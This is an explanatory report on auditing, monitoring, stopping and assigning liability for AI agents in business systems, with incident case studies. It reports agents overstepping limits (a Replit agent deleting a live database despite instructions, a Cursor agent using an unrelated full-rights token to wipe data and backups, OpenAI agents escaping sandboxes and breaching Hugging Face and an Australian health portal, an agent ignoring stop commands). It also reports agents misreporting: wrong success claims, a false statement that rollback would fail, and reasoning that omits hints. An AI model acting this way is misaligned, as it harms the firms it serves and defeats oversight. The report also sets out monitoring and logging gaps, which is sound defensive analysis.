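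Agents often claim success wrongly, as they did in Zapier's and Eon's tests, and their explanations of why they did something can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions and, when a model used a hint, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and exam questions differ from billing disputes, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's agents. But the experiment shows that a plausible explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

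An investigator can still use the agent's explanation as a lead. If the agent wrote that it found 30 licences in clause 4, the investigator can check clause 4. The record of actions should come from the platforms or a gateway, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. An agent that writes its own log could record a credit as issued when the finance system had refused it.

### What Microsoft's logs contain

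Administrators can answer several of the six questions by searching Copilot's audit records in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. According to Microsoft, the records can include the user, the agent's name and version, the model and its supplier, and each file or email involved. They also show whether Copilot read, created or modified each item, and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in it. The records include ID numbers for the prompt and response, but not their text.

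If auditing is on, customers automatically get these records for Microsoft's own products, including agents they build in Copilot Studio. For other companies' AI applications, they must enable a service that charges by the number of records. Microsoft (2026) planned to release wider monitoring of agents in Purview by the end of July, for customers with an E7 or Agent 365 licence.

Purview is separate from Entra, the directory in which an agent can have its own identity. Microsoft warns that Entra's audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default. If an agent has its own user account, its actions appear as those of a user, and an investigator must look up the account's number to find out whether it belongs to an agent. Other Microsoft documentation describes newer fields that give the type of agent behind an event, which should make agents easier to identify when those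 fields are filled in.

Audit logs have had gaps. In *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, Asböck (2026) blocked several agents and then searched the audit log for the blocks. The log recorded some of them but omitted those on SharePoint agents and Microsoft's ready-made agents. In 2025, a fault also left some of Copilot's file access out of the audit log, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025).

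A more worrying gap affected changes to the agents themselves. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that four kinds of change left no log entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off its conversation log and published the new version. Outsiders could then have questioned the agent anonymously, and Copilot's usual interaction record wouldn't have captured these conversations either, because it requires a logged-in user.

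Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but two became unreliable again within weeks. In March 2026, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring software and benefits from such findings, but an administrator can easily repeat its test by making a change, waiting a day and looking for the entry. Because the fault came back after a fix, the firm should repeat the test regularly.

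### Salesforce and ServiceNow

Salesforce's standard field history records the old value, the new value, the time and the user for each change to up to 20 fields on each type of record. ServiceNow's audit history holds similar details for the tables an administrator selects. Neither history shows which documents an agent read before making a change.

The "user" in the field history is the account that made the change. An Agentforce agent that serves customers normally has its own account, while one that helps employees runs as the logged-in employee, so a correction it makes can look like the employee's own work. Both companies can also store the steps of their built-in agents' runs, but separately from the field history. A deployer should have the agent change a test record, find the change in both places and check whether any shared value connects the two entries.

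### Claude Cowork, before and after

Anthropic's Cowork is an agent that can work with files on an employee's computer and with connected business software. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) stated that Cowork's activity didn't appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which lets customers retrieve records of how their employees use Claude. Anthropic told customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

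This no longer holds for customers on the Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced transcripts that combine prompts, responses and tool activity, and by late November Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* listed Cowork as covered. Audit logs are still a separate product. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists the events they record, which are mostly sign-ins, account changes and the creation or deletion of chats and projects. The list has no entry for an agent's tool calls.

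Customers on the smaller Team plan are in much the same position as in March, because the API is available only on Enterprise and on Claude Platform, the service for developers, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. A firm that builds its own agent on Claude Platform has to log prompts and responses itself, because the API doesn't provide them.

The transcripts would help with the disputed invoice, but they are incomplete. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that each tool result is cut off after 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer requests more. That is roughly 1,600 words, so an amendment at the end of a long contract could be missing from the transcript even though the agent had read it. If the contract was a PDF or a scanned image, the transcript shows only a placeholder. The transcripts also omit the model's internal reasoning and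 its standing instructions. For sessions on an employee's computer, they show what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device".

Team and Enterprise customers can also stream Cowork's events to their own monitoring systems. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes an identifier that links every event from one prompt, and a field that shows whether a person approved an action or a standing permission allowed it. Most logs record approval less clearly. The identifier links only Cowork's own events, so the firm still has to connect them to the credit in the finance system. Anthropic also warns that the stream doesn't replace an audit log for compliance.

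### What the law and auditors require

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Suppliers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if another law requires it. These duties were postponed and now apply from December 2027 at the earliest. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and judging a consumer's creditworthiness, but an agent that corrects business invoices would normally not count as high-risk.

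A firm whose agent does qualify should check its log retention settings. Microsoft says Copilot's audit logs last 180 days by default. That is slightly short of six months, which is always at least 181 days.

Accounting rules affect the invoice agent much sooner. Companies listed in the United States must maintain internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that make their accounts reliable. These procedures must record transactions in reasonable detail and give reasonable assurance that money moves only as management has authorised. The rules don't exempt transactions that an agent carries out.

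Auditors of these companies follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which already cover much of what an agent's log must provide. An auditor who relies on information from the company has to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it. For the invoice agent, the auditor could compare the number of credits in the agent's log with the number in the ledger. If the ledger shows 300 credits and the log shows 288, someone must explain why 12 are missing from the log.

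The PCAOB's standard on internal control also lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if nobody has changed the control and the company controls changes to its software. That works for the finance system's rule that rejects credits above $1,200, because the rule does the same thing every time. It doesn't work well for the agent's reading of a contract, which can differ between runs and may change when the supplier updates the model. I expect auditors to sample the agent's decisions as they would a clerk's.

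Short retention can make this impossible. If the agent issues the credit on 15 January, a 180-day log no longer contains it after 14 July, months before most of the annual audit work begins. OpenAI keeps the logs in its compliance platform for only 30 days and advises customers who need them longer to download them continuously. Anthropic keeps local Cowork transcripts for six years by default, but customers can set a shorter period. Cloud sessions have no default retention period, and Anthropic notes that deleting a chat also deletes any session Claude started from it.

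A program that requests only the sessions updated since its last download from Anthropic's API can permanently miss one that was still being indexed, so the period each request covers should overlap the previous one by a few minutes. To check for missed sessions, the firm can search an older week again and compare the number of results with the number it downloaded for that week.

### What to keep

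Disk space is rarely a good reason to log less. If each of the invented firm's 14,000 daily agent calls produced a 2-kilobyte entry, the log would grow by 28 megabytes a day, or about 10 gigabytes a year. Storing the model's full input takes more space. A 10,000-token contract included in the input at each of 20 steps adds about 0.8 megabytes of text, so 300 such tickets a day would add roughly 88 gigabytes a year. One firm can still manage that, and storing each version of the contract only once would remove most of it. Logging can cost far more with monitoring vendors that charge by volume.

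Confidentiality is a stronger argument against keeping everything. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in its transcripts, so a complete archive duplicates much of the CRM without its access rules. A security analyst who isn't allowed to open customers' contracts could read them in the archive, and so could an attacker who broke into it.

The firm can reduce this risk by logging a reference to each document with its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. Changing one character of the contract produces a different hash, so an auditor can later confirm which version the agent read even though the log doesn't contain the text. This works only if the firm keeps the old version, because nobody can reconstruct a contract from its hash.

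Logs of what agents do also record what employees do. Cowork's event stream always includes users' email addresses, even when the text of their prompts is switched off, and some older versions of the desktop application send that text unless an administrator prevents it. Approval times could show that a clerk accepts every credit within four seconds, which matters if approval is supposed to catch mistakes. But a manager could use the same data to rank clerks by speed, which would encourage them to check less.

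EU data protection law limits how long firms may keep personal data, and in some countries, such as Germany, employee representatives have a say in monitoring systems. Even where no law requires it, the firm should tell employees what it records and who may see the records. Managers can usually work with team totals, and investigators get access to individual entries only for a particular case.

A sensible compromise is to keep different parts of the record for different periods. The entries needed to answer the six questions are small and contain little confidential text, so the firm can keep them for as long as it keeps the invoice. It could keep full prompts and transcripts, under tighter access, until the auditors have finished with that year's accounts, and then delete them unless a dispute is still open.

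### Convincing someone outside the firm

Suppose the firm tries to take back the mistaken credit, and the customer objects that a manager approved it as a goodwill gesture. The firm produces a log that shows no manager was involved. The customer has little reason to trust the log, because the firm controls it and benefits from what it shows.

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an entry breaks the link to the next one. An administrator with full access could still recalculate every later hash and present a new, consistent chain. To detect this, the firm can send the latest hash each day to an outside party, such as a timestamping service or its auditor. A rewritten chain won't match the hashes that party holds.

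This proves only that nobody changed the entries after that day. It doesn't prove that they were true when the platform wrote them, or that the platform logged everything, as the missing entries in Copilot Studio show. A digital signature is similarly limited, because it shows that someone used the agent's key, but the firm controls that key. Booth and colleagues ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to prevent anyone from later denying an action, but they answer neither question.

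Records from different companies are more persuasive when they agree. PCAOB standards generally treat evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company. The agent's supplier may hold a transcript, and the finance platform may hold its own entry, neither of which the clerk can alter. But the supplier has an interest in the outcome if the customer blames the agent. The customer's copy of the agent's email is better evidence against the customer than anything in the firm's log. If that email gave "30 licences in your contract" as the reason for the credit and didn't mention goodwill, the customer's claim would be much harder to sustain.

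## Watching agents in use, stopping them and undoing their actions

An audit log helps an auditor months later, but somebody also has to read it while the agent is running, in time to prevent further damage. The firm then needs a quick way to stop the agent and a plan for repairing what it changed.

### What to watch

Five signals cover most of what a firm can observe from its platforms:

| Signal | Possible sign of trouble in the invoice agent | What the signal misses |
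|---|---|---|
| Volume | 150 calls per ticket instead of the usual 47 | Wrong credits issued at the usual pace |
| Unusual records | It opens contracts of customers who have no open ticket | Misuse of records it needs |
| Refused requests | 40 refusals in an hour, when a normal day brings six | Harm within its permissions |
| New combinations of platforms | It contacts the personnel system for the first time | Harm through its usual platforms |
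| Results | Clerks reverse 5 per cent of its credits instead of 1 per cent | Mistakes nobody has noticed yet |

The first four can raise an alarm within minutes, but an agent that misreads contracts triggers none of them, because it opens the right records at the normal speed. Only the results show that something is wrong. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes failures of this kind in an agent system in daily use. No detector flagged them, and people found them hours to months later.

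Results can also mislead, because a customer who receives too small a credit will probably reopen the ticket, but one who receives $1,200 by mistake has little reason to complain. The firm should therefore track the total credited each day as a share of the amount invoiced, and keep checking its random sample.

Some of the harm an agent causes is not recorded under its account. In March 2026, an employee at Meta acted on wrong advice that an internal agent had posted on a forum. As a result, engineers could see company and user data they had no approval to view for almost two hours, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. The agent's own log would have contained only the post, because it was the employee who acted on the advice.

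### Why alarms set for people misfire

Security teams often set alarms for accounts that don't behave like an employee's. A login at three in the morning or hundreds of records opened in an hour looks suspicious for an employee but is normal for an agent that runs day and night. If a firm investigates any account that makes more than 900 calls a day, and its average agent makes 1,400, that agent will set off the alarm every day until an administrator mutes the alarm.

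The opposite mistake is to trust an agent because it has logged in as a person. In 2026, US banks found signs of AI agents in customers' accounts, many of them apparently using valid logins that customers had given them, according to Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026), which relays Axios's reporting. A password check can't distinguish such an agent from the customer, or a welcome agent from an unwelcome one.

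Comparing each agent's activity with its own past activity and its workload works better. The invented firm's agents make 14,000 calls and close 300 tickets a day, or about 47 calls per ticket. If the number of tickets doubles, that ratio should stay about the same. After a change of model or permissions, the firm has to measure the normal level again, and it should watch the agent more closely until it has done so.

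### A second model as a monitor

A language model can read an agent's activity and pass suspicious cases to a person. Most public information about this comes from OpenAI, which monitors its own agents and has an interest in showing that it does so well. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system in which a model reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Such a review can find a pattern of bad behaviour but comes too late to stop the session. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a later version can pause a long session until the user has looked at the case and decided whether to continue.

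OpenAI expanded its monitoring system after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes now look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can examine the whole transcript. When OpenAI replayed the July activity, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. During a real escape in September, it raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

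The September case is stronger evidence than the replay, because in the replay OpenAI already knew what to look for. Neither case shows how many harmful actions the monitor misses or how many harmless ones it flags. The experiment with the salesperson's private notes showed that a monitor that reads one run at a time can't catch every violation. The monitor may also read text that an outsider wrote, so its only tools should be ones for raising an alert or pausing the agent.

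An alert is of little use unless someone acts on it. A monitoring tool warned OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and responders traced the activity to agents moving through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Under OpenAI's newer rule, teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

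The rule is worth copying even if a firm can't afford the monitor. Pausing an invoice agent for an hour over a false alarm delays some credits, but this usually does little harm. The employee on call needs the authority to pause the agent without first finding its owner.

### The order of intervention

If the cause is unclear and the possible damage is small, the firm can restrict the agent in steps:

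1. Slow the agent. The platform or gateway accepts fewer requests per minute, or holds every credit for a clerk. This limits the damage while someone investigates.
2. Remove write access. The agent can still read, so staff can watch what it tries to do, but the platforms refuse its changes.
3. Revoke its tokens on every platform, and stop the authorization server from issuing new ones.
4. Stop queued work and any agents it started. Scheduled credits, unsent replies and tasks passed to the contract agent can all continue without the invoice agent.
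5. Preserve the logs, the agent's instructions and memory, and the model version, and suspend automatic deletion.

Staff should go straight to the third step if the agent is deleting records or sending confidential data out. Before restarting anything, they should save whatever a restart would erase. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines how a restart or shutdown can cause an agent that was otherwise running correctly to violate its requirements.

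The steps for stopping an agent don't include telling it to stop, because it may ignore the instruction. Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, said an agent nearly emptied her inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop, according to Futurism. A platform can refuse an agent's requests without the agent's cooperation.

Switching off the agent is also not enough, because a platform typically checks the access token but not whether the agent that obtained it is still running. If an MCP server, another agent or a thief has a copy of the token, that copy keeps working. Many connections also use a refresh token, which lasts longer and can be used to get new access tokens, sometimes for months.

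Even revocation may not take effect immediately. Some platforms check every token with the authorization server, while others accept any correctly signed token until it expires. With the ten-minute tokens in the firm's inventory, the latter could accept requests for up to ten minutes after revocation. Removing the agent's permissions on the platform itself blocks these requests if the platform looks up permissions each time. Staff can confirm that the agent is locked out by sending each platform a harmless request with an old token and checking that it is rejected.

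### Reversing, compensating and restoring

The firm can undo some changes completely, while others leave effects outside its control. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that work through the screen, separates actions that a user can fully undo, such as clearing a draft, from those that need a compensating action, such as a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. It counts deleted archives and completed financial settlements as irreversible. For a firm's records, the practical difference is what the repair requires:

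| Change | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket closed by mistake | Reopen it | A short delay |
| Credit on an unpaid invoice | Post an opposite entry | The customer may have seen the credit |
| Email with a wrong promise | Send a correction | The customer may have relied on the promise |
| Supplier's invoice paid by mistake | Ask for a refund | The supplier may refuse or be insolvent |
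| Customer's prices sent to a competitor | Ask the recipient to delete them | The recipient knows the prices |
| Contracts deleted for good | Restore a backup | Changes made since the backup |

Database designers developed the saga pattern, a method for compensation, in the 1980s. It splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the program runs the compensating steps for the first three, usually in reverse order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this pattern to agents and requires explicit authorization for any action that has no compensation. It identifies rollback as the part of its design that current systems are furthest from supporting. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) likewise found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that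 even fewer systems could undo outside effects.

One reason is that somebody has to prepare to undo an action before it happens. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, each tool first saves what it would need to restore the old state, then makes the change and keeps a script that can reverse it. A tool that deletes a database, for instance, first saves a copy. Tools that send outside email or make payments have no such script, so the system delays calls to them until the agents whose work comes first have finished.

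If the firm restored last night's backup of the finance database to remove a few hundred wrong credits, it would also erase every payment and invoice employees had entered since. Backups are best for deleted or corrupted records, and staff should restore only the affected records where the platform allows it. The agent's credentials must not give access to the backups.

Agents can do harm when they try to repair their own mistakes. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents whose code failed after some of its changes had already gone through. In 30 of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they put the rate at 24.6 per cent. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something the agent had already done, and others deleted users' data or ordered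 the wrong product.

A filter that recognises repeated requests by their content would have caught every harmful change in at most 18 of the 30 cases. In another 30 cases, it would also have matched changes that the task required. Two identical credits might both be correct, so the platform needs a better way to recognise repeated requests than comparing amounts. The agents worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, so the rate may differ in a finance system. It is still high enough to justify giving the repair to an ordinary program and a clerk instead of an agent.

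### Four incidents

The best-known case of an agent deleting live data is from July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application on the coding platform Replit. Replit's agent had write access to the live database, so only Lemkin's instruction to make no changes protected the data. The agent deleted records on roughly 1,200 executives and about as many companies anyway. Lemkin found the loss himself when he returned to the project, probably within hours. The agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the platform would separate development databases from live ones.

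Salesloft Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites, held tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts. Attackers stole these tokens in August 2025, without any misbehaviour by the agent, and used them to export data between 8 and 18 August, according to Google's threat researchers. The researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

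One of the affected companies, the internet infrastructure provider Cloudflare, published a detailed timeline. The attackers copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August, and Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later, when the two suppliers notified it. It searched the stolen text for credentials, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, but it couldn't make the rest of the text confidential again. Removing the chat window from its website wouldn't have stopped the attackers, because they didn't need Drift to be running.

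The third incident involved an agent that the affected organisation had never deployed. On 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records or deleted anything.

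Nobody noticed an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal for 54 days. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, during a review of past runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and attributed the delay since August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government published its review's recommendations in November but not its findings, so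 the cause of that failure isn't public.

There are few detailed accounts of agents damaging records inside a company's own ticketing, CRM or finance platform. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) describes how ServiceNow's staff persuaded an HR agent to change salaries, but that was a security test. The closest well-documented case from 2026 involved PocketOS, which supplies car rental companies with software for reservations, payments and customer records. In that case, the agent reached the records through the company that hosted them.

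On 24 April, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's live database and backups with a single API call to the hosting company Railway, according to founder Jer Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been working in a test environment when its credentials failed. It found a token with full rights that someone had created for another purpose, and used it to delete a storage volume that also held the backups. The deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for an alarm to have helped.

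On Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies couldn't access their bookings. Crane pieced the bookings together from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and on Sunday evening Railway's chief executive recovered the rest within an hour from internal emergency copies, according to Ta Nea's *Αδιανόητο* (2026). PocketOS was lucky, because Railway's customers didn't know these copies existed. Railway now requires confirmation before deletions.

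### Why incidents don't reveal how often agents fail

These four cases show what can go wrong and which controls would have mattered, but not how common such failures are. Nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble or how many failures stayed secret. Crane and Lemkin posted about theirs, but a company whose agent has credited the wrong customers will more often repair the accounts without announcing it.

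Larger collections have the same problem. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* examined more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 cases of damage to organisations, 188 of which involved no attacker. Cyera sells security software, so its count may not be neutral. The 344 cases are about 5 per cent of the reports, but they don't show what share of agents cause damage, because the count doesn't include the number of agents in use.

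Public reports also make the typical failure look worse than it is. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rated nearly 60 per cent of the coding-agent incidents it analysed as high or critical severity, but people seldom report harmless mistakes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares failures in research papers with failures reported on GitHub and warns that the differences may only reflect what each source reveals. For its own agents, a firm can rely on its random sample instead.

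### A drill with 300 wrong credits

Firms should practise stopping agents and undoing their actions before they need to. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries advise organisations to test their response plans and focus on rapid containment and recovery, according to Cyber Daily. Firms can run these drills on test copies of their platforms, and each drill should assume that earlier controls have failed.

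In this drill, the supplier updates the invoice agent's model on Sunday, and the new version misreads one type of contract. From Monday to Wednesday, the agent issues 900 credits, including 300 wrong ones of $1,200 each. Someone has switched off the daily limit by mistake, and the employee who checks the random sample is on leave. On Thursday at 10:00, a clerk notices two unjustified credits and calls the person on duty.

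The first test is how quickly the team stops the agent. The agent has been issuing about 100 wrong credits per eight-hour day, so each hour of delay adds another 12 or 13, worth about $15,000. Because money is already going out, the team removes write access at once and then revokes the tokens. It finds 40 credits waiting in a queue and holds them. It then tries an old token on all three platforms and records when the last platform rejects it.

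Next, the team has to separate the 300 wrong credits from the 600 correct ones, because reversing all 900 would create 600 new mistakes. The log shows that 320 of the credits involved the contract type in question. A clerk checks these in eight hours, at 90 seconds each, and finds that 20 are correct. The team also checks 60 of the other 580 at random, in case the fault affected them too. If all 60 are correct, the error rate among the 580 is probably below 5 per cent but may not be zero, so a larger sample may be worth the time.

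The repair depends on what has happened to the money:

| Situation | Credits | Value | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice is still unpaid | 240 | $288,000 | Post an opposite entry and write to the customer |
| The customer has paid the reduced invoice | 50 | $60,000 | Invoice the missing $1,200 |
| The firm has paid out the credit | 10 | $12,000 | Ask for the money back |

An ordinary program posts the 240 entries from a list a manager has approved. It labels each entry with the number of the original credit, and the finance system rejects a second entry with the same label, so the team can safely restart the program if it fails halfway. The team tries five entries first and compares them with the invoices. A person writes the letters, because each customer has already received an email promising the credit.

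Recovering the other $72,000 depends on the customers' cooperation, and some may refuse. The team lists these 60 cases separately instead of counting them as recovered, then checks that the three groups add up to $360,000.

Before the agent returns to work, its owner tests the new model on old tickets that include the misread contract type, and an administrator restores the daily limit. The agent then gets new tokens, and a clerk approves every credit until enough careful checks have shown that the fault is gone.

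## Deciding who answers for an agent's action

In the drill, the firm can recover $72,000 of the wrong credits only if 60 customers cooperate. Somebody has to bear whatever they don't return, and the same goes for the single $1,200 credit on the disputed invoice. The firm has traced that mistake to an amendment filed under the customer's parent company, whose records the agent couldn't read. Six parties had some influence over the result:

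| Party | What it controlled |
|---|---|
| The billing clerk who asked | Whether to use the agent on this ticket |
| The head of billing, who owns the agent | The agent's purpose, permissions and limits |
| The firm, as deployer | Whether to use an agent at all, and how much checking to pay for |
| The maker of the CRM | How the search, access rules and logs work |
| The agent's supplier | The agent's design, and when its model changes |
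| The model's developer | How well the model reads a contract |

### Explaining, paying and taking the blame

"Who is responsible?" can mean who must explain what happened, who must pay for it, or who deserves blame. One party may be the answer to all three questions, but the answers often differ.

Whoever has the evidence should be responsible for explaining what the agent did. Inside the firm, that is the head of billing, who can see the agent's permissions and logs. The customer and the auditor will expect the firm to explain, because they deal with no one else on the list. If a new model caused the mistake, perhaps only the agent's supplier or the model's developer can explain what changed.

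Law, contracts and insurance determine who pays. A firm may owe a customer money even if every employee was careful.

It is fair to blame someone only if they could have known about the risk and had the power to prevent it, but didn't. The clerk couldn't see that the agent's search had missed a document. The head of billing chose the permissions, but may not have known that some contracts were filed under parent companies. Not knowing is no excuse, though, if the problem had been visible for weeks in the log of refused requests and nobody read it.

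A firm that starts with blame will probably learn less about the cause, because employees who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet.

### An agent can commit its firm

The best-known ruling on promises made by a company's software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying the ticket. The airline's web page ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay CA$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false information without taking reasonable care.

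Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". A company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Business Law Today points out that the decision has limited authority because the tribunal that made it isn't a court. Air Canada failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so it's unclear whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline.

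Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to believe the chatbot. The firm's customer had signed the amendment, so it would find it harder to show that its belief was reasonable. A firm can usually recover money it gave away by mistake, though a recipient who spent it in good faith may have a defence.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every US state except New York, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the party it commits. Under the official comments to the 1999 act, the program is a tool and its user is responsible for the results. The drafters considered programs that might one day learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the act's definition.

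These laws confirm that an agent can bind a firm, but they do less to settle what happens when the agent makes a mistake. The 1999 act lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program cancel the transaction under certain conditions. When both parties are companies, they generally have to rely on their contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

### Autonomy as an excuse

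California has since barred the argument that Air Canada seemed to be making. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. This wording covers the deployer, the agent's supplier and the model's developer.

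Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault, according to FindLaw's *California Civil Code § 1714.46*. The agent's supplier could therefore argue that the firm's permissions caused the wrong credit. The firm could reply that the supplier should have made the agent warn users when a search might be incomplete.

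A defendant might also claim that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that this claim should fail. Courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, and published incidents have made it well known that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. By that reasoning, a deployer accepts the risk that an agent will act unpredictably.

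AB 316 removes a defense but doesn't create a right to compensation, so a business with a purely financial loss still needs a claim under another rule. Many US courts reject negligence claims for such losses when the two companies have a contract with each other, because they expect the contract to divide the risk.

### When a software vendor answers too

In the leading case on vendors, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which sells personnel systems, and got none of them. Workday replied that it only supplies software, and that anti-discrimination laws apply to employers.

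Federal employment discrimination laws cover an employer's "agent" as well as the employer. Here, "agent" means a person or company that performs the employer's functions, not a program. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday over its screening software, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California let most of the case continue. Under her ruling, the test is which function the employer handed over, whether a person or software then performs it. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker hasn't taken part in hiring. Workday allegedly has, because its software rejects some applicants and recommends others. Mobley says one rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

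Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out graduates of historically black colleges, but the employers using it don't. The employers didn't intend to discriminate, so if the vendor can't be held liable, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. A June 2026 ruling let most of the claims proceed, including California claims by applicants from other states, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November, Workday asked Judge Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group. She will hear the request on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that each customer turns on and configures the tools, and that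 people at each employer decide whom to reject. It told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process".

Lin's reasoning would fit the invoice agent quite well, since the agent judges disputes instead of carrying out fixed commands. But the 2024 order interprets anti-discrimination statutes, which don't apply to invoices, so a business customer can't use it to make the agent's supplier pay for a wrong credit.

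Blycha and colleagues report that California sued the model developer OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case concerns public safety, so even a win for the state would do little to help a firm harmed by a misread contract.

### Two European laws that stop short of the invoice

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Many summaries still give the original date of 9 December, which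 the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed in May.

The directive wouldn't help the firm or its customer, because a wrong credit isn't a kind of damage it covers. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. The firm would have no claim even if the agent deleted its entire customer database.

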